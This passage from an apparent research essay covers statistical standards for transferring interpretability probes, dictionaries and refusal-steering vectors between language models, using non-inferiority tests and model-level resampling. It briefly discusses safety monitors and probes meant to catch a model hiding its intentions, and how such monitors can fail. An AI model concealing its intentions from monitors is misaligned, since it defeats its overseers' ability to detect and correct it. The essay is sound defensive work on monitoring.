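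The remedy also depends on having text from the region where the tool works. For refusal, a few harmful requests are enough. For a probe meant to catch a model hiding its intentions, researchers may have no clear examples to add. If that probe doesn't fire on the target model, they can't tell whether the model isn't hiding its intentions or the map never covered the probe's direction.

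## Matching the evidence to the claim

Papers can describe the same measurement very differently. If a refusal probe carried over to a chat model has a high AUROC there, the score shows that the probe separates refused prompts from answered ones, but not that the model uses the probe's direction to decide whether to refuse.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that overstatement is common. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In about half, a reader could take the wording as stronger than the evidence. The figure is rough because a language model classified the claims, and because the count depends heavily on whether "encodes" implies that the model being studied uses the information.

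Causal inference sorts evidence into three levels. Association covers what occurs together in the data, intervention covers what changes when a researcher changes something, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe's accuracy, however high, is evidence of association, while steering is an intervention.

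Claims about transferred tools only partly fit this ladder, so each claim needs its own tests. Splicing a dictionary into a model is an intervention, but it tests only whether the model's overall predictions are preserved. A tool that can control a property may also be poor at detecting it. For example, Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness but barely detected it.

| Claim | Minimum tests in the target | Reference | Controls | Result that refutes the claim |
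|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the activations | FVU, loss gap and KL divergence after splicing | Native dictionary with as many active latents | Partly random dictionary; noise with the activations' mean and covariance | Worse than native by more than the margin, or no better than the controls |
| Detects the concept | AUROC, and share of cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate; for a latent, the old label's score | Native probe; for a latent, its label's score in the source | Classifier on the text alone; shuffled labels; majority class | Worse than native by more than the margin, or no better than the controls |
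| Controls the behaviour | Effect and coherence over a range of strengths, including on prompts that steering should leave alone | Native vector at equal side effect | Several random directions; random source directions sent through the same map; wrong layer | Random directions do about as much, or the effect appears only where the output breaks down |
| Plays the same causal role | Effects on many outputs and later components, from adding and from removing the direction | The original direction in the source, and the native one in the target | Map fitted on shuffled pairs as a floor; two halves of the prompts as a ceiling | Effects in source and target agree no better than the floor, or have opposite signs |

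These results refute a claim about the tool, not the presence of the concept in the target.

### Choosing the margin before the test

To claim that a result is "worse by more than the margin", researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. Sadeghi and Becker called a steering direction better only if it beat the mean difference by at least 10 per cent. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6 per cent, so they reported a failure in all three models. Someone choosing the threshold afterwards could have picked 5 per cent and reported a success.

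A common way to report a successful transfer is that the carried and native tools showed "no significant difference". This is weak evidence, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two tools. Drug companies face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug works about as well as an existing one. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, describes the standard solution, a non-inferiority test. Researchers fix a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss they would accept, and conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies above $-\Delta$:

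$$\hat D-1.96\,\text{SE}(\hat D)>-\Delta,\qquad \hat D=\hat E_{\text{carried}}-\hat E_{\text{native}}.$$

If the new treatment is really worse by exactly $\Delta$, it passes this test only 2.5 per cent of the time.

For example, suppose a monitor has to flag unsafe answers, and a team will accept a loss of at most 5 points in the share it catches. The team runs both probes on 200 unsafe answers from the target, at the same false-alarm rate. Both probes catch 167 of them, only the native probe catches $b=13$, only the carried probe catches $c=9$, and both miss 11. The native probe therefore catches 90 per cent and the carried one 88 per cent. Because both probes score the same answers, the standard error depends only on the answers where they disagree:

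$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{22-0.08}}{200}\approx 0.023.$$

The difference is −2 points, with an interval from −6.6 to +2.6. It isn't significant, since the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes losses of more than 5 points, so the carried probe fails the non-inferiority test. With 2,000 unsafe answers and the same proportions, the interval would run from −3.5 to −0.5. The carried probe would then be significantly worse but would pass the non-inferiority test, because its loss would almost certainly be below 5 points.

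The margin should be based on the consequences of losing performance. The EMA warns against justifying it only as a fraction of the existing drug's effect, because a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. For example, if a monitor built for the new model catches 99 per cent of unsafe answers, a transferred monitor that keeps 90 per cent of that performance catches about 89 per cent, so it misses about 11 unsafe answers in 100 instead of 1.

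Unlike an ordinary significance test, a non-inferiority test is also more likely to succeed when the experiment is bad. If the test prompts are too easy, or the steering strength is so high that any refusal vector reaches 100 per cent, the two tools will look equally good. The guideline's preferred remedy is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo. If the existing drug doesn't clearly beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected a difference between the drugs either. Regulators often can't justify giving patients a placebo, but a transfer study can use a random direction as its placebo without harming anyone, so it should always include the third group.

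### Resampling models and not pairs

Pairs that share a model aren't independent, and ignoring this can make the error bars much too small. Suppose refusal recovery depends entirely on the target and varies between targets with standard deviation $\sigma$. With 10 targets and 10 sources for each, the average over the 100 pairs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$. Treating the pairs as independent would give $\sigma/\sqrt{100}$, which makes the interval about three times too narrow.

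Resampling models means drawing as many models as the study had, with replacement, and recomputing the average with each pair weighted by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was drawn. This is repeated a few thousand times. If a draw from models A, B, C and D gives A, A, C and D, the pair A→C counts twice, C→D counts once, and every pair involving B is left out.

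Resampling models instead of pairs can change the conclusion. When Armstrong and colleagues included task prompts in the map, recovery on the ARC questions averaged 88 per cent, with an interval of 81 to 93 per cent when they resampled pairs and 66 to 101 per cent when they resampled models. A team that required the whole interval to be at least 80 per cent would have declared success with the pair interval but not with the model interval.

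Even the wider interval describes an average over models and doesn't predict the result for a new model. With the ordinary-question map, refusal recovery ranged from 12 to 81 per cent across targets, well beyond the earlier interval of 37 to 70. A team with only one target can resample prompts and random seeds but not models, so its conclusion covers only that target.

### Separate results, on the right text

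Averages can also improve while a single case gets much worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' ablation test, adding task prompts to the map raised average recovery by 11 points. But in one target, Phi-3-mini, it lowered recovery from 21–69 per cent, depending on the source, to 4–13 per cent.

They traced the failure to scaling activations to unit length before building directions. Phi-3-mini still refused 81 per cent of harmful prompts with its own direction built from scaled activations, compared with 13 per cent with the one built from raw activations. The transferred directions closely matched the direction built from scaled activations and also failed. If that direction had been the only reference, the transfer would have looked successful.

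The test text has to come from the situation in which the tool will run, because results can depend heavily on the text, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits on several variants of the same task, which differ in surface features such as how many people a prompt mentions. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit found on one variant worked on the other, but not the reverse. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

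### Which differences between models matter

Skipping some of these tests saves work but requires assuming that an effect found in the source also holds in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such an assumption is justified. In their setting, researchers have run an experiment in one population and can only observe another. An effect is transportable if the researchers can compute its size in the second population from the experimental and observational data.

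Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, it is enough to reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means that researchers impose the treatment $x$, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, and the star marks New York. The same formula applies to one language model with two groups of users. Suppose a vector raises refusal by 60 points on requests about weapons and by 10 on requests about medicine. If the test set is split equally between them, the average effect is 35 points. If a tenth of real requests are about weapons and the rest are about medicine, the average effect is $0.1\cdot60+0.9\cdot10$, or 15 points.

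The formula assumes that the effect at each age is the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit by drawing a causal diagram and marking every mechanism that might differ between the populations. Any mechanism left unmarked is assumed to be the same. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over, and researchers have to establish the effect from scratch in the target population.

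For a tool at a given layer, three mechanisms need a decision:

- **The text** that reaches the model.
- **The earlier layers**, which turn the text into activations at the tool's layer.
- **The later layers**, which turn those activations into output.

A probe for a property of the text depends on the text and the earlier layers. If an update changed only weights after the probe's layer, the activations on any given text are identical, so the probe works as before. The effect of steering also depends on the later layers. If an update changed only weights before the steering layer, adding a vector to a given set of activations has the same effect as before, although the activations themselves may be different. Most fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so both kinds of tool need a new test.

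Matching activations can't replace that test. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about a population whose language skills differ from those in the trial. The difference may arise because people there are older or because they learn the language earlier. The data can fit either explanation, but each requires a different correction. Similarly, the made-up three-coordinate model had identical activations in source and target, but its later layers reversed the effect.

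Leaving any mechanism unmarked is hard to justify when two models were trained separately. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists architecture, size, training data and initial weights as differences that could matter, and argues that the field has no clear principles for when a finding generalises. It also points out that "the same" can mean several things, such as having the same function, sitting at the same depth or interacting with other parts in the same way.

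Trott tested a simple case, attention heads that look at the previous token, in nine differently initialised versions of each of four small Pythia models. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the model varied much more. So a claim about where something happens in a model can fail when only the random initialisation changes. He measured where the heads attend but not how they affect the output.

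Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt this way of thinking, but they list as an open question whether it can predict where an edit to a model will work. For now, researchers can use it to identify the assumptions that a claim of transfer relies on.

### An invented case

Suppose a team carries three tools, unchanged, from a base model to its chat version: a dictionary, a probe for harmful requests and a refusal vector. All the numbers are invented. The dictionary's loss recovered is 98 per cent, and the overlap of active latents between the two models is 0.35. The probe keeps 90 per cent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. The refusal vector produces 55 per cent of the native vector's effect, and a random direction of the same length produces 30 per cent.

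If the chat model's losses are like Mistral-7B's (1.70 when intact and 10.37 when ablated), 98 per cent loss recovered means a loss gap of 0.17, about twice the 0.08 of Mistral's native dictionary. The team can say that the base dictionary isn't grossly mismatched to the chat model, but they can't say that it describes the chat model as well as a native dictionary would, because they don't have one for that model to compare it with.

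If the dictionary keeps 100 latents active, an overlap of 0.35 means that about 52 of them are active in both models. That overlap doesn't justify reusing the base model's labels without checking them. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed what the latents mean, since small shifts around a threshold can lower the overlap just as much. Refitting the threshold and re-scoring the label would show whether the label still fits each latent the team wants to use.

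The probe gives the best result. The team can say that it detects harmful requests in the chat model if it beats a classifier that sees only the text. It may still not be good enough. If the native probe's AUROC is 0.96, the carried probe's is 0.914. With normally distributed scores and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the native probe catches 88 per cent of harmful requests and the carried probe catches 74 per cent.

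The steering result is the weakest. Recovery is $(55-30)/(100-30)$, or 36 per cent, when measured from the random direction instead of from zero. The result also fails Syed's rule, because 30 is more than half of 55. The team can claim that adding the vector makes the chat model refuse more often, but not yet that the vector controls refusal specifically. A random direction produces 30 per cent of the native effect, which suggests that the strength is too high for a fair test, so the team should repeat the comparison at lower strengths.

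Finally, the team can't say whether the direction plays the same causal role in both models, because it never measured what the direction does in the base model and recorded only one behaviour in the chat model.

### When less evidence is enough

A monitor needs only the evidence for detection, unless the model might be under pressure to hide the concept. Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that how exactly a method must recover a model's internal structure depends on the task. A yes-or-no classifier only needs the activations recovered up to an affine transformation, which keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering requires recovering the right subspace for the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual elements.

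The monitor still needs a strict test of the share of cases it catches, repeated after each update to the weights.

Exploration needs even less evidence. Someone who uses a transferred dictionary to get ideas about where to look in a new model, and then tests each idea there, loses only time if a latent means something different in that model.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, would go further and judge every tool by its practical results. They propose choosing measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, without worrying about whether the tool reveals the model's true structure. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the stand-in and fail at the real goal. This objection matters little for a monitor tested on real traffic, because the monitor is being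 tested on the task it is meant to do. It matters much more for a monitor meant to catch something that hasn't happened yet, such as a model hiding its intentions, because every available test is then a stand-in.

### When rebuilding is cheaper

For one probe or one steering vector in one target, a non-inferiority test rarely makes sense. The test requires a native tool for comparison, and a team that has built the native tool can use it. The test also needs more labels than the tool does. In the monitor example, if the carried probe's loss stayed at 2 points, the interval would stay below the 5-point margin only with about 470 unsafe answers, whereas a native refusal direction takes 16 prompts of each kind.

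Carrying a probe over to a new model is most attractive when that model offers few examples to learn from, but the shortage also makes the transfer hard to prove. GPT-OSS-20B gave about three unsafe answers in 200. Even if a carried probe caught all three, the 95 per cent interval for the share of unsafe answers it catches in general would extend down to 29 per cent. The team can write prompts designed to provoke more unsafe answers, or limit its claim to the models in which it could test the probe.

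A laboratory with many target models can test its whole procedure on several models for which it has native tools, then rely on the procedure for the next model. Drug regulators do something similar when they accept old placebo trials of an existing drug in place of a new placebo group. This assumes that the existing drug works as well now as it did in those trials, which is called constancy in the guideline. Regulators ask for a stricter margin where that assumption is doubtful. A laboratory has good reason to doubt the equivalent assumption when a new generation of models is trained differently from the ones it tested.

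Dictionaries are the main exception, because training one on the target model takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as fitting a map from the source model. Transferring a dictionary can therefore be worthwhile even though nobody could check all of its latents. The team can test only the few latents it relies on, and train the dictionary further on the target if too many of them fail.
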